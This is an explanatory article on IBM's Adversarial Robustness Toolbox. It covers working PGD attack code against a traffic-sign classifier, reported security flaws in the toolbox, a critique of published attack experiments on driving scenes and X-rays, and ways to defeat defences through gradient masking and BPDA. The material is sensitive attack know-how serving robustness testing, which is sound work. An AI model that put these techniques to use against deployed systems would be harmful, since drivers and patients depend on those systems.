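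Version 1.0 followed in 2019 and added support for older kinds of model, such as decision trees, and for tabular data. Version 1.4, in 2020, was the first to cover all four of ART's threats (evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference). According to IBM Research, it also extended the library from classifiers to object detectors and speech recognition. Work on driving scenes depends on the support for object detectors.

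According to the Linux Foundation, IBM moved ART to the foundation's AI branch, then called LF AI, in July 2020. LF AI (2020) announced in September that ART had joined, along with two other IBM toolkits, one for checking models' fairness and one for explaining their decisions. The branch, now LF AI & Data, has since promoted ART from its incubation level to its graduate level, citing wide adoption and contributions from several organisations. The US military funded some of ART's development. VentureBeat reported that IBM developed ART as part of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA, and LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* acknowledges DARPA's support.

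### Estimators and attacks

Each machine-learning library has its own commands for running a model and computing gradients, so an attack written for PyTorch won't run on a scikit-learn model. ART handles this by wrapping each model in an estimator, which provides a standard set of commands for attacks to use. Some models don't support every command (a decision tree has no gradient, for instance), which limits the attacks that will run on them.

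| Command | What it returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | A score for each label | Black-box attacks such as HopSkipJump |
| `loss_gradient` | The gradient of the loss for each pixel | FGSM, BIM and PGD |
| `class_gradient` | The gradient of each label's score | DeepFool |
| `get_trees` | The structure of a decision-tree model | Proofs about tree models |

An experimenter can also wrap an ordinary Python function that takes a picture and returns scores. If the function sends the picture to a commercial online service, only black-box attacks will work. Another wrapper replaces the true gradient with an estimate made from many predictions, so the experimenter can use a gradient attack such as PGD to simulate an attacker who can't see inside the model.

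Every attack has a method called `generate`, which takes a batch of inputs and returns altered inputs of the same shape. The experimenter can usually switch attacks by changing only the line that sets up the attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists 56 entries under evasion, though some are versions of the same attack for different libraries. The list includes every attack named in the previous section. Other entries, such as adversarial patches and an attack that simulates a laser beam, apply to detectors or physical objects.

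For printed attacks, ART offers expectation over transformation, with random rotations, crops, blurs and brightness changes. ART has no vehicle model, so users have to connect it to a driving simulator to test whether a car brakes.

ART's attacks don't always match the published originals. Its Carlini-Wagner L2 attack uses a different optimiser, and its L∞ attack is a simpler algorithm than the one Carlini and Wagner proposed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes both changes. A study that reports "Carlini-Wagner" results from ART should name the library and version, because the original code might give different numbers.

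### Defences, metrics and certificates

The library sorts its defences into five kinds, according to where they act:

- Preprocessors change the input before the model receives it. JPEG compression, for example, may remove some of the fine detail in a perturbation.
- Postprocessors change the output, for instance by rounding the confidence scores so that an attacker learns less from each query.
- Trainers change how the model learns, most often by adding attacked pictures to its training data.
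- Transformers take a trained model and produce a modified one.
- Detectors flag suspicious inputs, or suspicious examples in the training data.

Test results depend on whether the experimenter attaches a preprocessor to the estimator or runs it separately. If it is attached, ART calculates gradients back through the preprocessor, or approximates them where no exact gradient exists, so the attack takes the defence into account. If the experimenter instead compresses the images in a separate step after the attack, for example, the test simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, and the defence will probably look more effective than it is.

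ART also has metrics that each summarise robustness in one number. Empirical robustness is the average size of the change that a chosen attack needed to fool the model, relative to the size of the input. Loss sensitivity measures how steeply the loss changes around the test inputs. CLEVER estimates the smallest change that any attack would need, but a stronger attack may succeed with a smaller change than the estimate.

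A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer for a given input. Randomised smoothing, one of ART's certification methods, runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no L2 change up to a calculated size can alter it. This guarantee has a small, stated chance of error because the method samples the noise. It doesn't cover a sticker that changes the picture by more than the calculated size.

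### An evasion run on a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose an experimenter has trained a PyTorch network, `model`, to classify 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of road signs into 43 types. The array `x` contains 1,000 test photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, and `y` contains their correct labels. A complete white-box attack takes about a dozen lines of code.

```python
import numpy as np, torch
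from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent

clf = PyTorchClassifier(model=model, loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
                        input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=43,
                        clip_values=(0.0, 1.0), preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25))
eps = 8 / 255
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(clf, norm=np.inf, eps=eps, eps_step=2 / 255,
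                                  max_iter=40, num_random_init=5)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x)
x_noise = np.clip(x + eps * np.random.choice([-1, 1], x.shape), 0, 1).astype("float32")
for pictures in (x, x_noise, x_adv):
    print((clf.predict(pictures).argmax(axis=1) == y).mean())
```

The `PyTorchClassifier` call wraps the network and gives ART the loss function, the shape of a picture (three colour channels, 32 by 32 pixels) and the number of labels. `clip_values` gives the valid range of a pixel. With `preprocessing`, ART subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and divides the result by 0.25 before running the network, to match the scaling used in training.

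The next call sets up PGD with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attack moves each pixel 2 levels at a time, for 40 iterations, from each of 5 random starting points. The call to `generate` runs the attack, and the next line makes a control set of noisy pictures, in which every pixel moves 8 levels in a random direction. The loop prints the accuracy on the original, noisy and attacked pictures.

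If the network's accuracy is 0.95 on unmodified inputs, 0.94 with random noise and 0.12 under attack, the noise lowered accuracy by one percentage point and the attack lowered it by 83. The direction of the changes therefore caused nearly all of the drop under attack.

Calculating the attack success rate takes one more step, because `generate` did not receive the correct labels. The attack pushed each picture away from the label the network first gave it. If that label was wrong, the push may have led the network to the correct label. Suppose this happened to 15 of the 120 pictures that the network labelled correctly after the attack. Then the network still labelled 105 of the original 950 pictures correctly, and the success rate is 845/950, or 88.9%.

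The experimenter could pass the true labels to `generate` as `y`, but the ART paper advises against this in an untargeted attack because of label leaking. The perturbation can contain information about the label used to compute it, and a network trained on attacked pictures may learn to use that information, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

Some older tutorials won't run as written because versions after 1.0 moved the wrappers from `art.classifiers` and the attacks from `art.attacks` to the locations used above.

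### Mistakes that spoil a run

With the wrong settings, the same code may still run and print believable numbers. If the pixels go from 0 to 255 and the budget is still 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by only about 0.03 of a brightness step, so the attack fails and the network looks robust. If the pixels go from 0 to 1 and the budget is 8, the attacker can set every pixel to any value.

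Scaling the pictures before giving them to ART causes a less obvious error. After subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25, pixel values run from −2 to 2. A budget of 8/255 on that scale is only 2/255 on the original scale, a quarter of the stated strength. If `clip_values` is still set to 0 to 1, three quarters of the new range lies outside those limits and the clipping interferes with the attack. The noise control helps catch this clipping mistake, because clipping would turn every dark pixel mid-grey and accuracy would probably collapse under noise that should be harmless.

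An attack with too few iterations may never reach its budget. Five steps of 1/255 can't move a pixel by more than 5/255 from its starting value, even if the budget is larger. When the steps are enough to reach the budget, the search may still stop while the loss is rising. A simple check is to double the number of iterations and run the attack again. If accuracy falls much further, the first run was too short, and the experimenter should keep doubling until accuracy levels off.

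ART fills in any setting that the experimenter leaves out, and a default can't suit every dataset. A budget of 0.3 is common in tests on handwritten digits but is too large for most photographs. The number of random starts matters too. Readers need these settings to repeat an experiment, so a description such as "we used PGD from ART" isn't enough.

A fall in accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without a random-noise control. A network that drops from 95% to 60% may be vulnerable to attackers specifically, or it may be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would have lowered its accuracy as much. General fragility also matters on the road, where rain and dirt on the lens are common, but it calls for different tests and possibly a different fix.

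### Versions, maintenance and security

NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists support for version 8 and later of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors widely used in driving research. The release also added GREAT Score, a robustness measure based on generative models, and dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, though the online documentation still listed both in June 2026. Repeating an old experiment built on either library will require an earlier version of ART. The previous release mostly added new methods. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two more evasion attacks and a detector for adversarial examples.

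Development seems to have slowed since then. Version 1.20.1 came out on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest version listed by the download counter pepy.tech in June 2026. Eleven months is a long gap for this project, since releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases, on average about five weeks apart. Linux Foundation figures from July 2025 show contributors from 126 organisations but only three active maintainers who could approve changes, with a median response time of 30 days. The library is still used, with about 28,000 downloads in the month before pepy.tech's June count, though that includes automated downloads by testing systems.

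Three security flaws in ART became public in May 2026. All are in its component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on a cluster of computers, and all affect versions up to 1.20.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one in how the component loads model files. A PyTorch model file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the component loads it without the setting that blocks those instructions. An attacker who can put a file where the component looks for it can therefore run code on the machine.

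The other two flaws come from treating text settings as Python code. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes an attacker hiding code in the setting for the loss function or the training method. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* describes the same attack through the settings for input range and image shape.

releasealert.dev shows a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for each flaw. Red Hat, a software company whose OpenShift AI platform can run ART, gives the input-range flaw 8.8, on the assumption that the attacker already has some access to the system. It advises customers to let only trusted people create or change Kubeflow jobs. In July 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still named no fixed version for the file-loading flaw. The following month Red Hat listed four OpenShift AI components as unaffected by the loss-function flaw, because three don't contain the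 code and the fourth never runs it.

The traffic-sign example doesn't use the Kubeflow component, so these flaws don't affect it. But robustness testers often download other people's models, and an untrusted model file can be dangerous in any program that loads it without restrictions.

### Other toolkits

Foolbox and CleverHans are the best-known alternatives for image models. Foolbox, developed at the University of Tübingen, concentrates on evasion. It works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and can test a model at a series of budgets in one call, which is convenient for plotting accuracy against ε. CleverHans is older and smaller. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, helped start it, and researchers have used it mainly for its reference versions of standard attacks. Neither library offers ART's range of poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, or its support for tree models and tabular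 data, but Foolbox may be simpler for someone who only wants to run PGD on a PyTorch classifier.

Tools for testing language models work differently from ART. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many hostile prompts and checks the replies for signs of a jailbreak or leaked data. Microsoft's PyRIT can hold a whole conversation, using a second model to write each new attack and judge the answer. ART's list of evasion attacks doesn't include prompt injection or jailbreaks, while garak and PyRIT don't compute pixel changes to an image of a stop sign. A carmaker testing both its sign detector and a dashboard assistant that reads messages aloud would need a tool of each kind.

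## Toolbox experiments on driving scenes and X-ray images

Researchers in the Responsible AI Office of Infosys, an Indian IT services company, used ART to attack two image models, one that detects objects in street scenes and one that sorts X-rays of broken bones by type of fracture. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that every attack on the street scenes succeeded at least 99% of the time, but it leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the damage.

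### Three attacks on a street-scene detector

The detector was DETR-ResNet-50, a free download whose developers trained it on COCO, a general collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. Ahmed and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from a set of 22,200 driving scenes on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. They ran three white-box attacks from ART 1.18.1 with the default settings, then adjusted the settings by hand to get misclassification with less noise. With the adjusted settings, they got these results:

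| Attack | Budget ε | Step size | Iterations | Success rate | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | (single step) | 1 | 99% | 0.092 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100% | 0.064 |
| BIM | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 0.058 |

Mean perturbation is the average change per pixel, apparently on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a limit of 0.1 lets each pixel change by about 25 of 255 brightness levels. Tests on photographs more often allow 8 levels, including *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers object detectors. ART's default of 0.3, about 76 levels, had left obvious noise on the pictures, so 0.1 was an improvement. But it is still about three times the usual limit, and Ahmed and colleagues report no results for a smaller one, so their experiment doesn't show how well the detector would have performed with changes of 8 levels.

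### What counts as a success

Ahmed and colleagues don't say how many objects in a scene the detector had to miss or mislabel for an attack to count as a success. A detector may report a dozen objects in one street scene. Their printed examples show severe failures, with the detector finding nothing in some and labeling a car as a cat in others. But if one missed object was enough, a picture in which the detector missed only a distant traffic light would also count as a success.

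The standard measure for detectors is average precision. To calculate it, the experimenter tries to match each reported box to a real object that has the same label and overlaps it enough. Precision is the share of reported boxes that have a match, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence required for a box to count usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over all labels. The COCO version also averages over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. A perfect detector would score 1.

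Ahmed and colleagues report the detector's average precision on COCO, 0.42, but give no figure for the driving scenes before or after the attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) measured the same detector's average precision using their own adaptations of FGSM and PGD. They tested the detector on 5,000 COCO pictures and, after retraining it, on 1,871 pictures from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes.

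| Attack | Average precision, COCO | Average precision, KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.378 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.327 | 0.324 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.293 | 0.162 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.086 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.034 |

With FGSM at 0.1, nominally the budget that gave Ahmed and colleagues a 99% success rate, the detector kept 45% of its average precision on COCO and 23% on KITTI. The pictures differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show that a success rate near 100% is compatible with a detector that still finds a good many objects. PGD did far more harm than FGSM, a difference that doesn't appear in success rates of 99% and 100%. (The FGSM and PGD rows aren't at equal budgets, because Nazeri and colleagues use ε for the size of each PGD step and set a separate limit of 10 brightness levels.)

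Other researchers define an attack's success against a detector quite differently. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) defines it as the percentage by which average precision falls, so a drop from 33.26 to 2.93 (on a scale of 100) is a success rate of 91.19%. By that definition, FGSM at 0.1 had a success rate of 55% on COCO in the table above.

The result also depends on how confident the detector must be before it reports an object. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied this threshold on pictures that each contained one person. Against RT-DETRv2, a detector of the same general type as DETR, the attack succeeded 34.7% of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 68.6% at 0.7. Against another detector, GDINO-Tiny, the success rate was 4.5% at 0.1 and 81.2% at 0.4. An attack that only lowers the detector's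 confidence counts as a success at a high threshold and a failure at a low one. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which threshold they used.

They also ran no random-noise control. At 25 levels per pixel, noise alone could easily make a detector miss a small object, which a loose definition might count as a successful attack. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* includes such a control for a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans. FGSM changed 6.9%, 56.7% and 74.3% of the classifier's answers at three rising budgets, while random noise of the same sizes changed none. The rate at the highest budget varied widely by tumour type, with FGSM changing 98.5% of the answers for meningioma and 53.7% for glioma.

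All three attacks on the street scenes needed full access to the detector, DETR. A carmaker probably wouldn't use DETR unchanged, so an attacker might have to rely on transfer, where pictures made against one detector also fool another. Nazeri and colleagues tested this by showing pictures made against DETR to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. With the PGD pictures from KITTI (ε = 0.03), the drop in Faster R-CNN's average precision was 77.6% as large as DETR's, which would take Faster R-CNN from 0.553 to about 0.29. Nazeri and colleagues call this kind of transfer limited, and it is weaker than transfer between versions of DETR. Still, losing nearly half of a detector's average precision would be a serious problem in a car.

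### Why BIM looked stealthier than PGD

Ahmed and colleagues describe mean perturbation as the size of change needed to cause an error, and conclude that BIM is slightly stealthier. FGSM's figure of 0.092 isn't the change it needed, because the attack always uses its full budget. Its mean should be 0.1, minus whatever it loses when pixels reach pure black or white. ART has an option to search for the smallest budget that works, but the settings table shows it switched off. Ahmed and colleagues also reduced FGSM's step size to 0.0005, which has no effect unless that option is on.

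The difference between PGD and BIM comes from another setting, the step size, which was 0.1 for PGD and 0.05 for BIM. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) runs BIM as PGD with the random start switched off, although its documentation lists them as separate attacks. Ahmed and colleagues had set PGD's number of random starts to zero, so both attacks began at the original picture. Both also ran for 100 iterations with the same budget.

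Step size alone can explain the gap. With a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.1, a pixel can only be 0.1 below its original value, at that value or 0.1 above it. A step of 0.05 adds two positions, halfway to each limit. If the gradient's sign is random at each iteration late in a run, a pixel is equally likely to be in any of its positions, and its average distance from the original is 0.067 with the larger step and 0.060 with the smaller one. Ahmed and colleagues measured 0.064 and 0.058. The assumption of randomness is crude, but it gives almost exactly the right ratio. If they had swapped the step sizes, PGD would probably have been the stealthier attack.

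### Six attacks on an X-ray classifier

The second model sorts X-rays into ten types of fracture. Ahmed and colleagues report an accuracy of about 99% but don't say whether they measured it on images the model hadn't seen in training. Since every label is a fracture, an attack could make the model mistake a greenstick fracture for an avulsion fracture but couldn't make it label a broken bone as healthy. Ahmed and colleagues again used 100 images.

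| Attack | Access | Main settings | Success rate | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | White-box | ε = 1.0, 10 steps of 0.005 | 99% | 0.0187 |
| DeepFool | White-box | Up to 500 iterations | 99% | 0.0973 |
| FGSM | White-box | ε = 0.03 | 95% | 0.0175 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | White-box | 20 values of c, 10 iterations each | 83% | 0.0040 |
| Pixel | Black-box | 10 iterations | 61% | 0.0002 |
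| SimBA | Black-box | Up to 3,000 iterations, step 0.125 | 47% | 0.0075 |

These success rates are easier to interpret because a classifier's answer either changes or doesn't. They are good evidence that this classifier is fragile. FGSM changed 95 of 100 answers with a perturbation budget of about 8 brightness levels, although this experiment also lacks a noise control.

The table doesn't show which attack is best, because the attacks ran under different limits. BIM's budget of 1.0 would allow any image, but 10 steps of 0.005 can't change a pixel by more than 0.05. Its effective limit was therefore about 13 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM, and it changed only four more answers than FGSM did. The Carlini-Wagner attack had 10 iterations for each value of c, compared with 10,000 in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Even allowing for ART's different optimiser, the search may well have stopped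 too soon, which would explain the 83% result.

SimBA's 47% success rate is also far below the 98.6% that Guo and colleagues reported against an ImageNet classifier. Ahmed and colleagues write that SimBA succeeded on "almost all 100 images" in the same sentence that gives the 47%. They later conclude that black-box techniques make adversarial examples easy to generate, but their two black-box attacks were the least successful of the six, and they ran none against the street-scene detector.

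DeepFool looks for the smallest change that will work, but its mean perturbation in the table, 0.097, is the largest of the six and more than five times FGSM's. In the paper's tests of seven image filters, DeepFool's mean perturbation ranges from 0.001 to 0.018. Ahmed and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The lower values fit better with how DeepFool works, so the 0.097 is probably a mistake or comes from a faulty run. They also set the overshoot across the decision boundary to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2% in the original DeepFool. The perturbation is multiplied by one plus the overshoot, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, so there was no overshoot.

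The pixel attack has the smallest mean, 0.000185, and Ahmed and colleagues single it out as particularly hard to detect. The mean is small because the attack changes very few pixels. In a dark X-ray of 10,000 pixels, brightening two pixels by 0.93 gives a mean of 0.000186 and leaves two bright dots that a radiologist might well notice. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.000186 gives the same mean, but that change is about a twentieth of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to record.

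The L∞ size would distinguish the two pictures (0.93 against 0.000186). *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, which uses SimBA as a baseline, reports L2, L∞ and structural similarity, a score of how alike two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and pattern.

### What a sound version would report

Ahmed and colleagues could repair most of the street-scene experiment without adding any new attacks. A sound version would report:

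- Average precision on the driving scenes before any attack, and after each attack at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. BIM and PGD would have the same step size, or the experimenter would drop one of them.
- The same measurements with random noise.
- How many pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights disappeared, changed label or appeared from nowhere, at a stated confidence threshold. A car labelled as a cat is still an obstacle with a box around it, so it may matter less than a pedestrian who vanishes.
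- Results at different numbers of iterations, to show whether each attack had finished. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does this for BIM and PGD, tracking average precision from 0 to 20 iterations with a budget of 8 levels and the same step size for both.
- The largest change to any pixel, the L2 size and the number of pixels changed, with successful and failed attempts kept apart. The pixel attack's mean in the X-ray table is about 60% of its mean in some of the filter tests, and the attack succeeded on 61% of pictures. Perhaps one average included the failures as zero change and the other left them out.
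- A margin of error. With 100 successes in 100 pictures, the true rate could still be about 97%, and SimBA's 47% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

The X-ray experiment needs the same controls and equal budgets, plus an accuracy figure from pictures that played no part in training.

### Road signs

*Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) tested FGSM and PGD on a network that classifies 47 types of American traffic sign in the LISA dataset. Both attacks cut its accuracy from more than 84% to less than 10%. FGSM's effect grew quickly with the perturbation budget, while PGD kept accuracy low at every budget tested.

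*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) tested three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, against FGSM and PGD. On German signs, FGSM with a budget of 0.03 caused modest declines in all three. The signs, networks and training all differ between the two papers, so neither result reliably predicts how another classifier would respond. An experimenter who sees so little damage from FGSM should also test PGD before calling a network robust.

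### Tables of numbers

ART can also attack models that work on tabular data, such as records of network traffic, where rules of thumb from image experiments can fail. *FortiNIDS* used ART to test systems that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. It trained a neural network as a substitute and attacked it with FGSM and PGD, both with a budget of 0.1. PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, a setting chosen to keep experiments comparable rather than to maximize the attack's strength. PGD reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, whereas FGSM reaches it in one step.

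PGD can therefore be weaker than the simpler FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this in classifiers of phishing links and network traffic. They score a model by its average accuracy as the budget rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per column, so a lower score means a stronger attack. On one set of network records, FGSM lowered a small neural network's score to 0.713. PGD lowered it only to 0.761 with ten steps of 0.01, but to 0.679 with steps of 0.05.

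Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the weak result to the way projection interacts with the scaling of tabular data. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can cover only a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05, which can cover all of it, PGD overtakes FGSM.

Their experiments with decision trees revealed a less obvious way for an attack test to mislead. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), a black-box attack available in ART, changes one input value slightly and estimates the gradient from the change in the model's score. XGBoost, a popular model built from many decision trees, gives the same score until a value crosses one of its thresholds. Most small changes therefore have no effect, and ZOO estimates a gradient of zero. On phishing links, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.981 with no attack.

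Square Attack, which is also in ART, lowered the score to 0.362 by trying random changes and keeping the ones that helped. A tester who stopped before running it would have called the model almost perfectly robust. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. The tests used 300 records and a single run, but sampling error couldn't produce such a large gap between the two attacks.

It is less clear what the 0.362 means for a real phishing filter. Many columns in the phishing data can take only two or three values. If a column is 1 when an address contains a certain symbol and 0 when it doesn't, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the attack can change a 0 to no more than 0.15, a value no real address could have. Rajhans and Khawarev argue correctly that phishers control most of these features, but a phisher can only switch a two-valued one on or off. They acknowledge a related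 problem with network traffic, where the number of packets limits the number of bytes and an attack may produce a combination that no real connection could have.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built AURORA, a tool that handles the impossible records attacks can create. Suppose three columns stand for the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP, and a record has the values (1, 0, 0), meaning TCP. An image-style attack might change them to (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and fool the model. AURORA can repair such a record by setting the highest value to 1 and the others to 0, which in this case restores the original and cancels the attack. It also gives less weight to records that have changed too much, so a record within a set distance of the original counts in full, and one at twice that distance counts for a tenth. Silva and colleagues also criticise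 ART for making its more advanced robustness measures optional, which leaves users to decide which ones to run.

AURORA's published checks for invalid records all concern categories, so a record with more packets than bytes might still pass. *URET*, a toolkit from IBM Research (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), lets the user specify such dependencies between columns. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues noted that ART didn't support this. URET searches for a sequence of permitted edits that fools the model, rather than adding small numbers to a record. It can apply these edits to the original object, such as a program file that must still run afterwards.

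## How defences fare when the attacker adapts

Ahmed and colleagues also tested defences against their own attacks. They ran the attacked pictures through seven image filters, and for the X-rays they trained a second classifier using defensive distillation. They then counted how many attacked pictures the model labelled correctly. None of the attacks appears to have been adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked stronger than these.

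### Filters and distillation on the X-rays

The table gives the percentage of attacked X-rays that the model labelled correctly. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Total variation denoising smooths a picture while keeping its sharp edges, and feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels.

| Attack | Median filtering | Total variation denoising | Feature squeezing | Distillation |
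|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 34 | 36 | 17 | 94 |
| BIM | 1 | 17 | 8 | 79 |
| DeepFool | 9 | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| FGSM | 1 | 22 | 13 | 57 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 71 | 83 | 24 | 90 |
| Pixel | 98 | 90 | 18 | 62 |
| Average | 36 | 43 | 14 | 71 |

Of the seven filters, total variation denoising had the best average and feature squeezing the worst, but results varied widely around these averages. Median filtering restored 98% of the X-rays after the pixel attack but only 1% after BIM. The pixel attack leaves a few isolated dots. If eight pixels in a three-by-three block have a brightness of 0.2 and the attacker sets the ninth to 0.95, the median is still 0.2 and the dot disappears. BIM changes nearly every pixel slightly, so the median shifts too. Median filtering brought the BIM images only about 9% closer to the originals.

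Some of the seven filters are near-duplicates. Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian blur are the same operation from two software libraries. ART's spatial smoothing is a median filter, and its scores are within a point of median filtering's for five of the six attacks.

Feature squeezing changed the X-rays by an average of 0.21 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than ten times as much as any attack did. Turning every pixel pure black or pure white would change a picture with evenly spread brightness by 0.25, so the setting was probably far too strong. After the pixel attack, feature squeezing restored 18%, against 97% for Gaussian blur, which suggests that the filter itself ruined the pictures. Ahmed and colleagues don't report running the filters on unattacked X-rays, which would have shown whether it did.

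On the street-scene detector, the filters restored less than 1% of the original predictions, even though the test favoured them. Ahmed and colleagues applied the filters to finished attacks, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to them.

Distillation looks much better at 71%, and Ahmed and colleagues call it promising. Their printed example shows one attacked X-ray that the original classifier gets wrong and the distilled one gets right, so they seem to have computed the attacks against the original classifier and then tested the distilled one on them. If so, the 71% measures how poorly these attacks transfer between the two networks. An attacker with white-box access to the distilled classifier would attack it directly.

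A simple control would be to train a second classifier without distillation and test it on the same pictures. If it also got about 71% right, distillation would have contributed nothing. Ahmed and colleagues trained the distilled classifier on only 100 X-rays and don't report its accuracy on unattacked ones. They also attacked 100 X-rays, and if these were the same 100, the distilled classifier had been trained on the clean version of every test picture.

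### How distillation hides the gradient

Defensive distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. It relies on a setting called the temperature, T, in the formula that converts a network's raw scores Z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures at that temperature and record its probabilities for every label.
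3. Train a second network, the student, to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the student with T set to 1.

The student was meant to learn a smoother function, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Early tests seemed to confirm that it did, but the Carlini-Wagner attack then defeated the defence on every image.

Most of the apparent protection came from rounding. Suppose T is 50 and the student learns to assign a probability of 98.2% to the correct label and 1.8% to one other label. The raw scores for the two labels must then differ by 200, because exp(−200/50) is 0.018. When T is set back to 1, the other label's probability is about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the picture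 unchanged.

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that an older attack worked again once they divided the student's raw scores by T before computing probabilities. Their own attack, published at a conference in 2017, uses the raw scores directly, so the rounding doesn't affect it. The X-ray table's 90% for the Carlini-Wagner attack is consistent with this, because it apparently comes from pictures made against the undistilled classifier.

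### Gradient masking and how to get around it

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but leaves the examples themselves in place. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out:

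- The defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding.
- The defence changes the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differs on every run.
- The defence feeds its output back through a network many times, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

Rounding the input can block gradient-based attacks such as FGSM without making the model any harder to fool, as the linear model with 1,000 pixels shows. Its weights are 0.05 or −0.05, and moving every pixel by 0.03 in the right direction lowers its score by 1.5. Suppose a filter first rounds every brightness to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM fails. But if the pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.03 pushes about 30% of them, or 300 pixels, past a rounding point, and each of those moves by 0.1. The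 score falls by 300 × 0.05 × 0.1, which is again 1.5.

An adaptive attacker gets the direction back by leaving the filter out of the gradient calculation:

1. Run the picture through the filter and the model, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered picture.
3. Use that gradient to change the unfiltered picture, as if the filter had done nothing.
4. Repeat from the new picture.

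This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. It works when the filter's output looks much like its input, as it does with most filters that leave a picture recognisable. If the filter changes the picture too much, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that behaves like the filter. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

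Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They got around all seven, at least in part. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later one that broke all thirteen of the defences it examined, published between 2018 and 2020. Several of the thirteen had been published with adaptive tests, but these were too weak.

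Some warning signs are easy to check. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a strong one, black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so the white-box attack must be failing for some other reason. Athalye and colleagues list this sign and four others:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
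- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some pictures.

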